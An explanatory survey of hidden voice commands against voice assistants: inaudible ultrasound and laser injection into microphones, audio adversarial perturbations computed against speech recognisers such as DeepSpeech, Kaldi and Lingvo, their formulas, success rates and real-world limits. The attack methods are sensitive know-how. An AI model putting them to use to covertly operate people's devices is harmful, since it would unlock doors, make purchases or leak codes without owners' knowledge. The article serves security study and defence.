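# Hidden Voice Commands: When a Machine Hears an Instruction That People Do Not

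## How voice assistants hear, and what a hidden command is

A hidden voice command is a sound that a voice assistant recognises as an instruction but people nearby do not. Voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, are programs in smart speakers, phones, cars and apps that act on spoken instructions. Anyone who can get a sound into the room can try to operate them, and since at least 2016 security researchers have shown several ways of doing so without the owner noticing. Some of these commands are outside the range of human hearing, some sound like static, and others are embedded in songs.

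Suppose a video playing on a laptop carries a command at a pitch too high for the viewer to hear, and an Alexa speaker in the same room picks it up and opens a smart lock. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) describe this case in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, and they showed on their own devices, in a controlled setting, that such signals can operate commercial assistants. *Acoustic Cybersecurity* (2023) reports a cruder demonstration, in which a YouTube video made an Amazon Echo Dot speak a death threat aloud. The paper itself claims that the command in the video was inaudible.

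### From the microphone to the action

The microphone converts changes in air pressure into an electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a filter removes most of the signal above about 20 kHz (20,000 vibrations per second), and a converter turns the rest into numbers. An iPhone produces 16,000 of these numbers every second.

They go first to a small detector that runs all the time and listens only for the wake word ("Alexa", "Hey Siri"). Apple has described its own detector in unusual detail. The software cuts the stream into frames of about a hundredth of a second and measures how much energy each frame contains at each frequency. A neural network takes about twenty frames at a time and assigns a probability to each of about twenty classes of sound, which are the pieces of "Hey Siri", silence and other speech. When high probabilities appear in the right order, a score rises,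 and if it passes a threshold, Siri wakes. A near miss makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds in case the user tries again. A larger network and then Siri's server check the result, and the server can put the phone back to sleep if the phrase was something else, such as "Hey Seriously".

The assistant sends whatever follows the wake word to the speech recogniser, the model that turns sound into text. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker streams the request to Amazon's servers, where software transcribes it, interprets it and carries out the action. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, describe three stages in the recogniser. Preprocessing turns the waveform into a series of spectra. A neural network then estimates which speech sounds each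 spectrum could belong to, and a decoder uses a dictionary and a grammar to search for the most likely sequence of words. They worked with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, and their partial reverse engineering of an Echo's firmware suggested that Amazon's device also used Kaldi.

The transcript matters for security because it leaves out the sound. "Open the front door" reads the same whether the owner said it, an actor said it on television or a computer assembled it out of noise. Some systems check the sound again before acting. Apple's later design examines both the acoustics and the wording of the whole utterance to judge whether someone was addressing the device. But Apple built these checks to catch accidental activations, and an attacker deliberately chooses the sort of command people give an assistant. Some newer assistants have no separate transcript because they run on audio-language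 models, which are large language models that take sound directly as input. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such models.

A person in the room has only a few chances to notice a spoken command being processed. They may hear the command itself. When an Echo detects its wake word, a light turns blue, and the owner can also switch on a short tone that plays whenever audio goes to the cloud (on a few models it is on by default). The spoken reply can also reveal the command, as when Siri answers that the door is open. After that, the only signs are the result of the action and the request history in the app. The scoring, transcription and interpretation happen quickly and out of sight. There may also be no wake word to hear, because Amazon's Follow Up Mode lets users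 make further requests without repeating it. Amazon turns this mode on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the service.

### What people hear and what a model computes

Young, healthy ears respond to sound between roughly 20 Hz and 20 kHz, and the upper limit falls with age. Sensitivity varies greatly within that range. Xia and colleagues place the most sensitive region between 2 and 5 kHz and treat sound above 16 kHz as inaudible. That is a reasonable working rule for adults, but some people, especially children, can hear higher tones if they are loud enough. A microphone does not lose its high-frequency range with age as ears do, and it can pick up signals that nobody in the room hears.

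People can also miss sounds well within the range of human hearing because of auditory masking, in which a louder sound makes a quieter one inaudible when the two are close in pitch or time. In a quiet room, a person might just hear a cat scratching a post at 10 decibels. With a vacuum cleaner running, the scratching might have to reach 26 decibels to be heard, which is 16 decibels of masking. Masking is strongest between neighbouring frequencies because the inner ear sorts sound into bands, and a loud tone interferes most with quiet tones in its own band. To compress a recording, an MP3 encoder uses measured hearing thresholds to work out which parts the rest will mask, and discards them.

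People rely on context as well as sound to understand speech. At a loud party, they can follow sentences they only partly hear, because the topic and the words they did catch narrow down what the missing sounds could be. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) point out that garbled speech is easier to make out when the listener has a clue about what it says. A hidden command therefore tends to sound obvious to anyone who has just read the caption of a demonstration, whereas someone watching a film has no caption and no reason to expect an instruction to a phone.

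The recogniser's designers copied only some features of human hearing. Apple's detector passes each spectrum through a mel filter bank, a set of frequency bands weighted according to measurements of human perception. The same step smooths away fine detail that comes from the vibration of the speaker's vocal tract. This kind of preprocessing is meant to keep what identifies the words and discard the pitch of the voice and the echo of the room, but people use much of what it discards. Lepori and Firestone describe an attack that exploits this difference. A program strips a spoken command of the features the recogniser ignores, and the recogniser still transcribes the result correctly, while people hear a harsh noise.

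In masking, the ear loses a quiet component under a loud one, but the quiet component still adds to the numbers in the frame and can change the recogniser's output. The recogniser uses some context, because its decoder gives higher scores to word sequences that its dictionary and grammar make likely, but it has no information about the scene. A person who hears "turn off the alarm" from a cartoon knows that nobody in the house has asked for anything. The recogniser can also detect words that nobody spoke. Apple's engineers write that their models sometimes "hallucinate" the wake phrase in other sounds, and they attribute this to how often the phrase occurs in the training data.

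### Audio adversarial examples

An audio adversarial example is a sound computed so that a model's output differs from what a person hears. In the usual case the attacker starts from an existing recording and adds a small change to it, the perturbation:

x′ = x + δ, chosen so that F(x′) = y′

Here x is the original recording as a list of numbers, δ is the perturbation, F is the recogniser, and y′ is the phrase the attacker wants F to output. For example, x might be ten seconds of a song and y′ might be "open the front door". At 16,000 numbers per second, the attacker has 160,000 values to adjust slightly.

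Schönherr and colleagues find δ by adapting the procedure engineers use to train neural networks. In training, the software measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates how each of the network's internal weights contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The attack keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts the recording until the output is y′. Many different perturbations will produce the same phrase, and the attacker needs only one. Schönherr and colleagues trace the weakness to the size of the networks. A function with so many parameters has regions where training has not constrained its output, and these need not correspond to anything a person would notice.

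The formula does not settle what counts as a "small" change. Earlier work on images limited the numerical size of the change, but Schönherr and colleagues object that applying such a limit to sound ignores how people hear. Their method takes its limits from the MP3 thresholds, so it allows larger changes where the recording will mask them and hardly any where it will not. They fed the results to the recogniser as files. Playing a sound over the air, through a loudspeaker and into a microphone, adds echo and background noise, so a perturbation that works as a file may no longer work.

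The formula does not cover every hidden command. Lepori and Firestone distinguish "perturbed" examples, which start from a recording that people recognise, from "fooling" examples, which people hear as noise but the machine transcribes as words. The stripped-down commands described above are of the fooling type, and some researchers would not call them adversarial examples at all. The inaudible command in the opening case exploits a weakness in the microphone rather than the recogniser. After passing through the microphone, it reaches the recogniser as more or less ordinary speech, which the recogniser transcribes correctly.

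Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. The nudging procedure needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send in sounds and see what comes out. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists two kinds of black-box attack. Occam, which targets commercial cloud services, uses only the recogniser's final decisions. Devil's Whisper queries the hidden model to build a substitute for it, pairs the substitute with a stronger recogniser whose workings are known, and computes the sound using both.

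Keeping a model private does not guarantee that a commercial product is safe from white-box methods. Chen and colleagues assume full access to the weights, arguing that many companies publish their audio-language models or close relatives of them. Sounds that they computed on their own machines then worked against commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft. Xia and colleagues did not need any model's weights, because their attack depends on how microphones behave.

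### Four ways to be unaware

People can fail to recognise a command for quite different reasons, and a warning that helps with one may be useless for another.

People may hear nothing of the command, as with the viewer and the laptop. The same is true when a well-made perturbation is hidden in a song, because the listener hears only the song. A less well-made perturbation adds a crackle or an echo that the listener may wonder about.

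People may hear a stripped-down command, but it sounds like a burst of static. A careful listener could become suspicious without knowing what the noise was for. Noticing that something sounds odd (awareness) is different from understanding what was said (comprehension), so the two need separate tests. People comprehend more of such noise than they can write down.

People may hear a hidden command as speech but not understand it. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, looked for nonsensical word sequences that would trigger a target command. They found several, and participants in their tests could not tell what the sequences meant. Someone who overheard one would recognize it as speech, but would probably take it for a foreign language or a joke.

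People may also understand every word of a command without realising that a machine is about to act on it. Schönherr and colleagues mention television commercials in which someone spoke a purchase command in a normal voice, and Amazon's devices reacted. Viewers took the words as part of the programme, while the devices processed them as a request. This case is "hidden" only in the widest sense of the term, but it is the one that requires no technical skill.

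### Why any voice will usually do

All four depend on the assistant accepting a command from a source other than its owner, and most assistants do so by design. Apple writes that it built the basic "Hey Siri" detector to respond to "anyone in the vicinity", and added a comparison with the owner's voice to reduce annoying false alarms. A kitchen speaker has to work for the whole family and for visitors. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* says that after a user sets up Voice Match, Google's voice recognition feature, on a shared device, guests may be able to use that user's linked music and video services. According to an older Google help page, if nobody has set up Voice Match and the person who installed the device allows personal results, anyone can get those results. The page adds that a voice similar to the owner's might get through even with Voice Match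 on.

In tests of 17 devices, Guenevere Chen, one of the three researchers behind the opening case, found that those running Siri required the owner's voice, which an attacker would have to steal. The others accepted any voice, even a robotic one (UTSA, *Uncovering the unheard*, 2023). These results are three years old, and current devices may differ. Xia and colleagues knew of no assistant that checked the speaker's voice during the command itself, rather than only during the wake word. Apple's later design compares the rest of the utterance with the owner's voice on personal devices such as iPhones, which partly protects those devices but not shared speakers.

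A voice check does not establish that a person is speaking. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) describes Echo speakers that acted on commands from their own loudspeakers, such as those in a radio station the device was playing. The Echo could not distinguish its own output from a request by someone in the room. In practice, these assistants treat any command audible in the room as authorized.

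## Commands that make no audible sound

Since 2017, research groups have made phones and smart speakers act on spoken commands played as ultrasound, which is sound above 20 kHz. A small distortion in the microphone makes this possible, even though speech lies mostly below 8 kHz and the device's filter removes most of what lies above 20 kHz.

### How ultrasound turns into speech

In an ideal microphone the voltage is exactly proportional to the sound pressure. A 30 kHz tone produces a 30 kHz voltage, and the filter removes it. Real microphones and their amplifiers deviate slightly from this, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the deviation with a squared term:

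output = A·s + B·s²

Here, s is the incoming sound at a given moment, A is the microphone's ordinary gain, and B is the strength of the distortion, which is normally small. The squared term creates frequencies that the incoming sound did not contain. If two tones arrive together, the output also contains tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies.

Suppose an attacker wants the device to record a 1 kHz tone. The attacker lets that tone control the strength of a 30 kHz tone, called the carrier, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its radio wave. Write a for 2π·1,000·t and c for 2π·30,000·t, where t is the time in seconds. The signal is then

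s = (1 + cos a)·cos c = cos c + ½ cos(c − a) + ½ cos(c + a)

The right-hand side consists of three tones, at 30, 29 and 31 kHz, and people can hear none of them. In the microphone, the squared term gives

s² = ½(1 + cos a)² + ½(1 + cos a)²·cos 2c

The second part lies around 60 kHz. The first part multiplies out to

½(1 + cos a)² = ¾ + cos a + ¼ cos 2a

This signal consists of a constant, a 1 kHz tone and a weaker 2 kHz tone. The 1 kHz tone is the difference in frequency between neighbouring tones in the air (31 − 30 and 30 − 29 kHz), and the 2 kHz tone is the difference between the outer two (31 − 29 kHz). Both now exist as voltages inside the device, although neither was present in the room.

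The filter cannot prevent the new tones because they form in the microphone and amplifier, before the signal reaches it. It removes the 29, 30 and 31 kHz tones and everything around 60 kHz, but it passes the 1 and 2 kHz tones because they fall in the band it is meant to preserve. A stricter filter in the same place would not help, since any filter that removed these tones would also remove speech.

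Speech is a mixture of many tones, and the microphone shifts all of them down together. If v, the waveform of a spoken command, replaces cos a, the low part of s² becomes ½ + v + ½v². The v term is the command, and the v² term is distortion, like the 2 kHz tone above, that leaves a trace a defence can look for. To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues recorded the word "Hey" from an ordinary loudspeaker and from ultrasound, then compared the acoustic features that recognisers use. The ordinary recording differed from the original by 3.1 on a standard measure and the ultrasonic one by 7.6. Recognisers usually cope with anything below 8, so the ultrasonic copy was only just usable.

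The squared term also explains why everyday ultrasound does not set off phones. Halving the sound's amplitude cuts the term to a quarter, so faint ultrasound has almost no effect and an attacker needs a very strong signal. In the DolphinAttack experiments, the signal measured 125 decibels ten centimetres from the loudspeaker, which would be close to painful at an audible pitch.

### The first tests

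Researchers had used the effect earlier in 2017. A system called BackDoor sent data to microphones by ultrasound and jammed microphones used to spy on conversations, but the receiving device needed extra software to decode the data. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, wanted an unmodified device to record a command that its own assistant would accept. They turned computer-generated speech into ultrasound and played it in a closed meeting room to an Android phone three metres away and an Amazon Echo two metres away. In 50 trials on each device, the phone obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time, and the Echo added milk to the shopping list 40 times. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. Their paper reports no test with listeners, and a rival group later wrote that the attack had become partly audible at this range.

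DolphinAttack, from Zhejiang University, covered far more products. Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech recognisers, among them Siri, Google Now and Alexa, on 16 device models, including phones, a smartwatch, laptops, an Echo and an Audi car. They counted an attack as successful only if the recogniser got every word right. Nearly every device was vulnerable by that standard, but the maximum distance at which the attack worked ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres. An iPhone 4s and the Echo responded from more than a metre and a half away. The Audi responded at 10 centimetres, and an iPhone 6 Plus woke at 2 centimetres but then failed to recognise the command. A portable version built around a phone worked from up to 27 centimetres away.

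Siri was supposed to wake only for its owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice and then tried "Hey Siri" in 89 others, and 35 of them woke it. They used an iPhone 4s, a 2011 model, so the result is weak evidence about the voice checks on phones today.

### Why more power gives the attack away

An attacker can get more range by turning up the loudspeaker, but loudspeakers have the same flaw as microphones. When one loudspeaker plays the 29, 30 and 31 kHz tones at high power, its own squared term produces an audible 1 kHz tone. If the signal carries a spoken command instead, bystanders start to hear the words.

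In 2018 Roy, Shen and colleagues presented a way around this, called LipRead, in a paper also titled *Inaudible Voice Commands*. LipRead first divides the signal between two loudspeakers. One plays only the 30 kHz tone, so it produces no difference tone. The other plays 29 and 31 kHz and leaks only the 2 kHz distortion. All three tones combine at the microphone. To suppress the remaining leak, they split the command into narrow frequency bands and gave each band its own loudspeakers. The tones within a band are so close together that most of their differences fall below 50 Hz, where human hearing is poor.

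Roy and colleagues used an array of 61 small loudspeakers to wake an Echo in half of the attempts at 24 feet (about 7 metres), and a Samsung phone at up to 30 feet. They sent 984 commands to the Echo and 200 to phones, with household and office noise playing in the background. The slicing reduced the leak from almost 5 decibels above the threshold of hearing to between 5 and 10 decibels below it. They compared the measured leak with a standard hearing curve, which gives good evidence for an average ear but is weaker than a test in which people listen for something odd.

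A later, long-range version of DolphinAttack reached an iPhone X at 19.8 metres and an iPhone SE at 10 metres, according to *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025). It used 40 loudspeakers and an external power supply, which people would notice in a public place such as a café.

Ultrasound can become audible in other ways. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that several uncoordinated ultrasonic sources playing at once can produce audible by-products, which could reveal an attack. Air also slightly distorts very strong ultrasound, and Roy and colleagues occasionally found traces of this distortion.

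### Through a table, or by light

Two projects in 2020 delivered commands without sending sound through the air. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent the ultrasound through a tabletop from a small vibrating disc fixed underneath. The vibration spreads through the table in all directions and enters the phone lying on it, where the microphone distorts it into speech as before. Fifteen of the 17 phone models they tried carried out the commands, 11 with Google Assistant and four with Siri, and it made almost no difference whether the phone lay face up or face down. The attack worked at 30 feet along a metal table, the longest they could get. It also worked through glass and fibreboard but failed on a fourth kind of table.

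Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table to pick up the assistant's replies, so an attacker could hold a conversation with it. In one demonstration, the phone read out a one-time passcode from a text message so quietly that its owner would probably miss it. The attack requires access to the table beforehand.

Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that the tiny microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. If the brightness of a laser beam follows the waveform of a spoken command, so does the microphone's voltage. The light produces the speech signal directly, without a squared term. To find the cause, they opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. Light on the chip produced a signal, which stopped when they covered the chip with opaque resin. Light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with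 the sound, also produced a signal. They concluded that the light disturbs the electronics and probably also makes the membrane vibrate.

*Light Commands* reports tests on 17 devices in which a laser beam carried the voice commands. A test counted as a success only when the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. Every device was vulnerable. At the power that US rules allow for a laser pointer, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus responded from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones needed a stronger beam, and their maximum range was only 5 to 10 metres. In the most realistic trial, a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill accepted a command sent from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

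The owner's settings affected what an intruder could do with such a command. Sugawara and colleagues found that Google and Alexa speakers with voice recognition on refused to make purchases for unfamiliar voices but would still unlock doors for them.

### Distance, angle and obstacles

Air absorbs ultrasound much more strongly than speech, so the signal fades quickly with distance, and the squared term makes a weak signal even weaker. Solid barriers are a bigger obstacle. LipRead worked from outside a house with the windows open but failed when the doors and windows were shut. Furniture in the way also shortens the range. Roy and colleagues suspected that a more powerful amplifier might send the signal through a wall or a closed window, but they did not show it.

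Most of the published distances were measured in favourable setups. In the DolphinAttack tests, the loudspeaker pointed straight at the microphone that responded best. Noise also reduced recognition, particularly of longer commands. In office noise, an Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" in every attempt. In simulated street noise, it recognised that command in 30 per cent of attempts and "Hey Siri" in 90 per cent.

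Light, by contrast, easily crosses a hundred metres and a closed window, but it needs a clear line to the small opening over the device's microphone. Many smart speakers have their microphones on top, so the attacker has to be higher up, as in the bell tower. For the corridor tests, Sugawara and colleagues turned the devices to face the beam. The range can also end abruptly. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

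An attack through a tabletop needs no line of sight, and other objects on the table do not block it. But Ning Zhang, one of the SurfingAttack researchers, told SciTechDaily that putting the phone on a tablecloth would protect it, because vibration passes poorly from a hard surface into soft woven fabric.

The attacker also needs a suitable sound source close to the device. Most phones in 2017 could not play sound above 24 kHz, and the DolphinAttack researchers found that most of the devices they tested responded best to frequencies above or close to that limit. The near-ultrasound that Xia and colleagues hid in online video matters because ordinary loudspeakers can play it. An attack with true ultrasound usually requires someone to bring equipment into the building or just outside it.

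### What researchers have found since 2025

Manufacturers have had nine years to deal with the microphone problem, and some older phones show that they can. In 2017, the iPhone 6 Plus largely resisted DolphinAttack. In 2020, the two phones that withstood SurfingAttack were a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+. But researchers still found the flaw in other devices in 2025.

Ning and colleagues set out to build a portable device with the range of the large arrays. Their MetaAttack uses an acoustic metamaterial, a part whose internal shape blocks some frequencies and strengthens others. The metamaterial suppresses the audible leak and concentrates the ultrasound, and the device fits in a travel bag. Across five assistants (Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and the Chinese assistants XiaoAI and Xiaoyi), commands succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average at 8.85 metres. That is slightly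 farther than LipRead's range with the Echo, with far less equipment. Ning and colleagues assume that the phone is idle and its owner is not looking at the screen.

Inaudible commands can also still travel through tabletops. Different frequencies move through a solid plate at different speeds, so over longer distances the parts of a command arrive out of step and the words smear. SurfingAttack kept this distortion small through its choice of vibration. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reshapes the command in advance so that the table's distortion largely undoes the change. It also imitates the owner's voice from a recording of about five seconds. The median activation rate across six smartphones was above 89.8 per cent, but this measures how often the assistant woke, which is easier than getting it to recognise a long command.

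Together these results make it unlikely that the industry has fixed the problem, but six phones and five assistants are too few to show how common it is among devices now on sale. In both papers, the researchers carried out attacks they had invented themselves, and none of this work includes evidence of real burglaries or thefts by ultrasound.

### A fault in the microphone, not the recogniser

Strictly speaking, none of these commands is an audio adversarial example, because the recogniser makes no mistake. Anyone who played back the device's recording would hear the command too. Roy and colleagues found that a standard open-source recogniser transcribed their ultrasonic commands about as accurately as commands from a human speaker. The 2019 survey therefore classifies these attacks as "out-of-band signal injection", meaning that a sensor picks up a signal outside the range it was designed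 for.

The test results fit this account. Siri responded at 175 centimetres on one iPhone but only at 2 centimetres on another, so the hardware must explain much of the difference. The Huawei Mate 9 resisted SurfingAttack, while a Xiaomi phone with the same version of Android and the same assistant did not. The recogniser still has some influence. On one device with two assistants, waking Facebook's Portal assistant took six times as much laser power as waking Alexa through the same microphone. But neither training a recogniser to withstand perturbations nor replacing it with an audio-language model would close this route, because the voice agent would still depend on a microphone.

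A person in the room hears no instruction and has no chance to object before the device acts, whether the command arrives as ultrasound, as light or as a perturbation in a song. The device's records may not help them tell these cases apart. To check whether a speaker without a screen had accepted a command, Sugawara and colleagues looked in the account's history, where the command appeared as a line of text like any other request.

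## Commands hidden inside audible sound

An attacker who uses audible sound can play it through an ordinary loudspeaker and does not depend on distortion in the microphone. But people nearby hear the sound, so it must not be recognizable as a command. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers developed three ways to disguise it: making the command sound like noise, adding a small change to an existing recording, and placing that change where the recording would mask it.

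### Speech reduced to noise

Older speech recognisers work from a short summary of each frame of sound. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, reduces a frame of 410 numbers to 13 that describe the broad shape of its spectrum. Many different sounds have almost the same summary, and people can understand only some of them as speech. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) looked for sounds that keep the summary of a spoken command but not its other details.

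Their simpler method came from earlier work by Tavish Vaidya, one of the team. A program computes the summary of a spoken command and then builds a new sound from it, with noise in place of the missing detail. The team did not know how Google's recogniser computed its summary, so they worked by trial and error. They kept a version if a phone recognised it and they could not understand it. This second check is unreliable because the researchers already knew the words. They misjudged one of their three commands, "call 911", which most listeners understood.

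Researchers played the stripped-down commands to a Samsung phone and an iPhone, both running Google's assistant, from about three metres away in a conference room, while recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall played overhead. The phones recognised 60 per cent of these commands, compared with 85 per cent of the same commands in normal speech. They recognised "OK Google" in 38 of 40 attempts, slightly more often than the normal version, but "turn on airplane mode" in only 18 and "call 911" in 16. The phones did not detect speech at all beyond 3.5 metres, or when the command was less than 5 decibels louder than the background noise.

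Carlini and colleagues then attacked Sphinx with full knowledge of its workings. They first built sounds from the exact summary of a recording, but this worked no better than trial and error had. Their results improved when they stopped imitating a recording and worked from the list of speech sounds in the command. In normal speech each of these sounds lasts for perhaps a dozen frames, and people rely on that duration, but Sphinx needs only a few frames. The team therefore computed a very short noise for each speech sound and joined the noises together.

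Sphinx recognised over 90 per cent of the phrases generated this way. A test through a loudspeaker used a single command to take a picture, which took 32 hours to compute. It was played 100 times from half a metre away in a quiet room. Sphinx recognised it 82 times, and people almost never did. This is good evidence that a machine can accept a command that people cannot understand, but it comes from one command and a recogniser without a neural network.

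### A small change to an existing recording

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, left the original recording almost as it was. They attacked DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser that Mozilla had released openly, and searched for a quiet perturbation δ that would make it transcribe a recording x as the chosen phrase y′:

minimise |δ|² + c·ℓ(x + δ, y′), with the peak of δ below a limit τ

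The term |δ|² measures the size of the change, and the loss ℓ measures how far the recogniser is from outputting y′. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is very small, the optimal solution is to change nothing, and the recogniser transcribes the original words. If c is very large, the program reaches the phrase but does little to keep the change quiet. Whenever the program finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the limit τ and tries again, until it can find no quieter one.

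Defining the loss takes some care, because the same phrase can be spoken at many speeds. Fifty times a second, DeepSpeech assigns a probability to each letter and to a blank. A decoder then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so that "nn–o" and "n–oo" both become "no". The probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to it, and the loss is

ℓ = −log P(y′)

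A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 6.9. The loss approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1. The program lowers the loss with the nudging procedure described earlier.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech and chose ten wrong transcriptions for each. All 1,000 attempts produced exactly the chosen transcription. On average, the added perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, with a peak about one thirty-fifth as high. They compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. In the louder cases, the perturbation was only 15 decibels quieter than the speech.

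Each extra letter in the target phrase required a perturbation about a tenth of a decibel louder, while a longer original recording made the attack easier. Carlini and Wagner explain the second effect with another experiment, in which a perturbation more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech was enough to make DeepSpeech output nothing for a spoken sentence. Silencing a sound is therefore easier than creating one. A long recording already contains many of the sounds in the target phrase, and the perturbation can silence the others. Starting from classical music took more computation, and the perturbation was on average only 20 decibels quieter than the music.

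They also made the perturbation quieter, on average 38 decibels below the speech, by no longer adjusting the audio for letters that DeepSpeech already transcribed as intended. This worked reliably only with a simple decoder. With the more thorough decoder that DeepSpeech can also use, the transcript was often close to the target phrase but did not match it.

### Putting the change where masking hides it

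The limit τ applies equally to a loud chorus and to the pause after it, although people would notice the same crackle much more easily in the pause. A masking threshold corrects for this by specifying how loud an added sound must be, at each moment and frequency, before a person can hear it over the recording.

The calculation starts from the threshold in quiet, which is the faintest sound a person can hear at each frequency when nothing else is playing. A program then finds the strong peaks in the recording's spectrum. Each peak raises the threshold at its own frequency and, by a smaller amount, at nearby frequencies. The program combines these effects into one curve for each short stretch of sound. The curve is high where the recording is loud and falls to the threshold in quiet where there is nothing to mask a change.

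Schönherr and colleagues scaled every adjustment in the nudging procedure to the room left under this curve. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost and completion date of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you."

The limit made the attack harder. With the same amount of computation, it raised the share of target words that Kaldi got wrong from 1.4 to 64 per cent, although it made the perturbation much less audible. Schönherr and colleagues reduced the errors to 36 per cent by timing each target sound to fit the sounds already in the recording, which also made the perturbation quieter.

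Those figures come from a setting that allowed the perturbation to exceed the threshold by up to 20 decibels, so a high success rate does not mean that every perturbation stayed below it. When Schönherr and colleagues let the computation run for longer, 91 to 98 percent of attempts produced an exact transcript. The rate was highest for speech recordings under the loosest of three limits and lowest for music under the strictest.

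Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the threshold part of the objective:

minimise ℓ(x + δ, y′) + α·M, where M is the average over all frequencies k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here, θ(k) is the masking threshold at frequency k, p(k) is the level of the perturbation there, and α sets the weight given to audibility. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels adds nothing to M, and one of 46 decibels adds 6 before averaging. Because the objective doesn't penalize loudness itself, a fairly strong change under a loud note adds no penalty, while a faint one in a pause may add a large one.

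In practice the program could not solve the whole problem at once, so Qin and colleagues split it into two steps. They first searched for a small perturbation that produced the phrase, as Carlini and Wagner had done, and then reshaped it to fit under the threshold. During this second step, the program raised α while the attack was succeeding and lowered it when the attack failed.

Researchers tested 1,000 audiobook recordings on Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser that was among the best of its time. They chose a complete sentence as the target for each recording, and a program adjusted the sound until Lingvo transcribed that sentence exactly. This succeeded for all 1,000 recordings. Lingvo had transcribed only 59 per cent of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. It was more reliable on the altered ones because they had been fitted to Lingvo itself.

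### Why a file that works can fail in a room

Carlini and Wagner, Schönherr and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues obtained all these results by feeding files directly into the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner report that their perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, so they describe the real-world threat as limited.

A loudspeaker cannot reproduce every waveform. Carlini and colleagues found in 2016 that their method often produced sharp spikes that a speaker's membrane could not follow. The room then adds echoes. If a reflection travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound, it arrives about a hundredth of a second late. In a recording with 16,000 samples per second, that echo is a weaker copy of the sound, shifted by 160 samples. Real rooms add many such copies, and the microphone also picks up background noise.

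Speech survives this fairly well because its main features are strong and last for many frames, but the same treatment scrambles a perturbation, which is a precise pattern of tiny values. When Qin and colleagues tested both in simulated rooms, Lingvo's word error rate on ordinary speech rose from about 4 to 15 per cent. The success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero for both their own perturbations and those made by Carlini and Wagner's method.

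To allow for the room, the attacker includes it in the calculation. Let T stand for everything that happens to a sound between the file and the recogniser. The attacker does not know the exact T, so the program minimises the average loss over many possible ones:

minimise the average over T of ℓ(T(x + δ), y′)

In each step, the program simulates a room with a random size, echo, and loudspeaker and microphone positions, then adjusts δ so that the recognizer outputs the phrase after the sound has passed through that room. A perturbation that works in hundreds of these rooms has a good chance of working in a new one. The same approach works for background noise if T adds random noise.

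A perturbation that works across many rooms has to be louder than one made for a single fixed path. For a single path, the program can exploit very fine details of how the recogniser responds. For many rooms, it can use only the features that remain after every kind of echo, and it has to make them strong enough to leave a margin. Carlini and Wagner found that a perturbation that withstood slight random noise was about 10 decibels louder (roughly three times the amplitude), and one that withstood MP3 compression was about 15 decibels louder (five to six times the amplitude).

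Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms to compute their perturbations and 100 others to test them. The speech recogniser transcribed the phrase exactly in 63 per cent of cases, and in 65 per cent when they allowed a slightly larger change. They were then able to push the perturbation back under the masking threshold for about four in five of the examples, but the success rate dropped to 50 per cent. Most listeners could still hear something wrong with the recordings. Making a perturbation work across different rooms conflicts with making it hard to hear, and Qin and colleagues write that their examples did not yet fully work when played in a real room.

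Other groups got perturbations to work through real loudspeakers, but with more noise or shorter phrases. CommanderSong, a 2018 attack that hid commands in songs, changed the music noticeably. According to Qin and colleagues, an attack by Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma from the same year worked well on phrases of two or three words but not on full sentences, and in one case the perturbation was louder than the original recording. The 2016 team had corrected for the loudspeaker by playing and recording each sound as they computed it. They could reuse the resulting command on that loudspeaker, but it might not work on another.

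### Commercial systems

Amazon, Apple and Google do not publish the models inside their assistants, so none of the calculations above applies to them directly. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used a substitute model, as described earlier, and hid the commands in music. Their project page lists targets including speech services from Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with Google Home, Google Assistant, Siri, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana.

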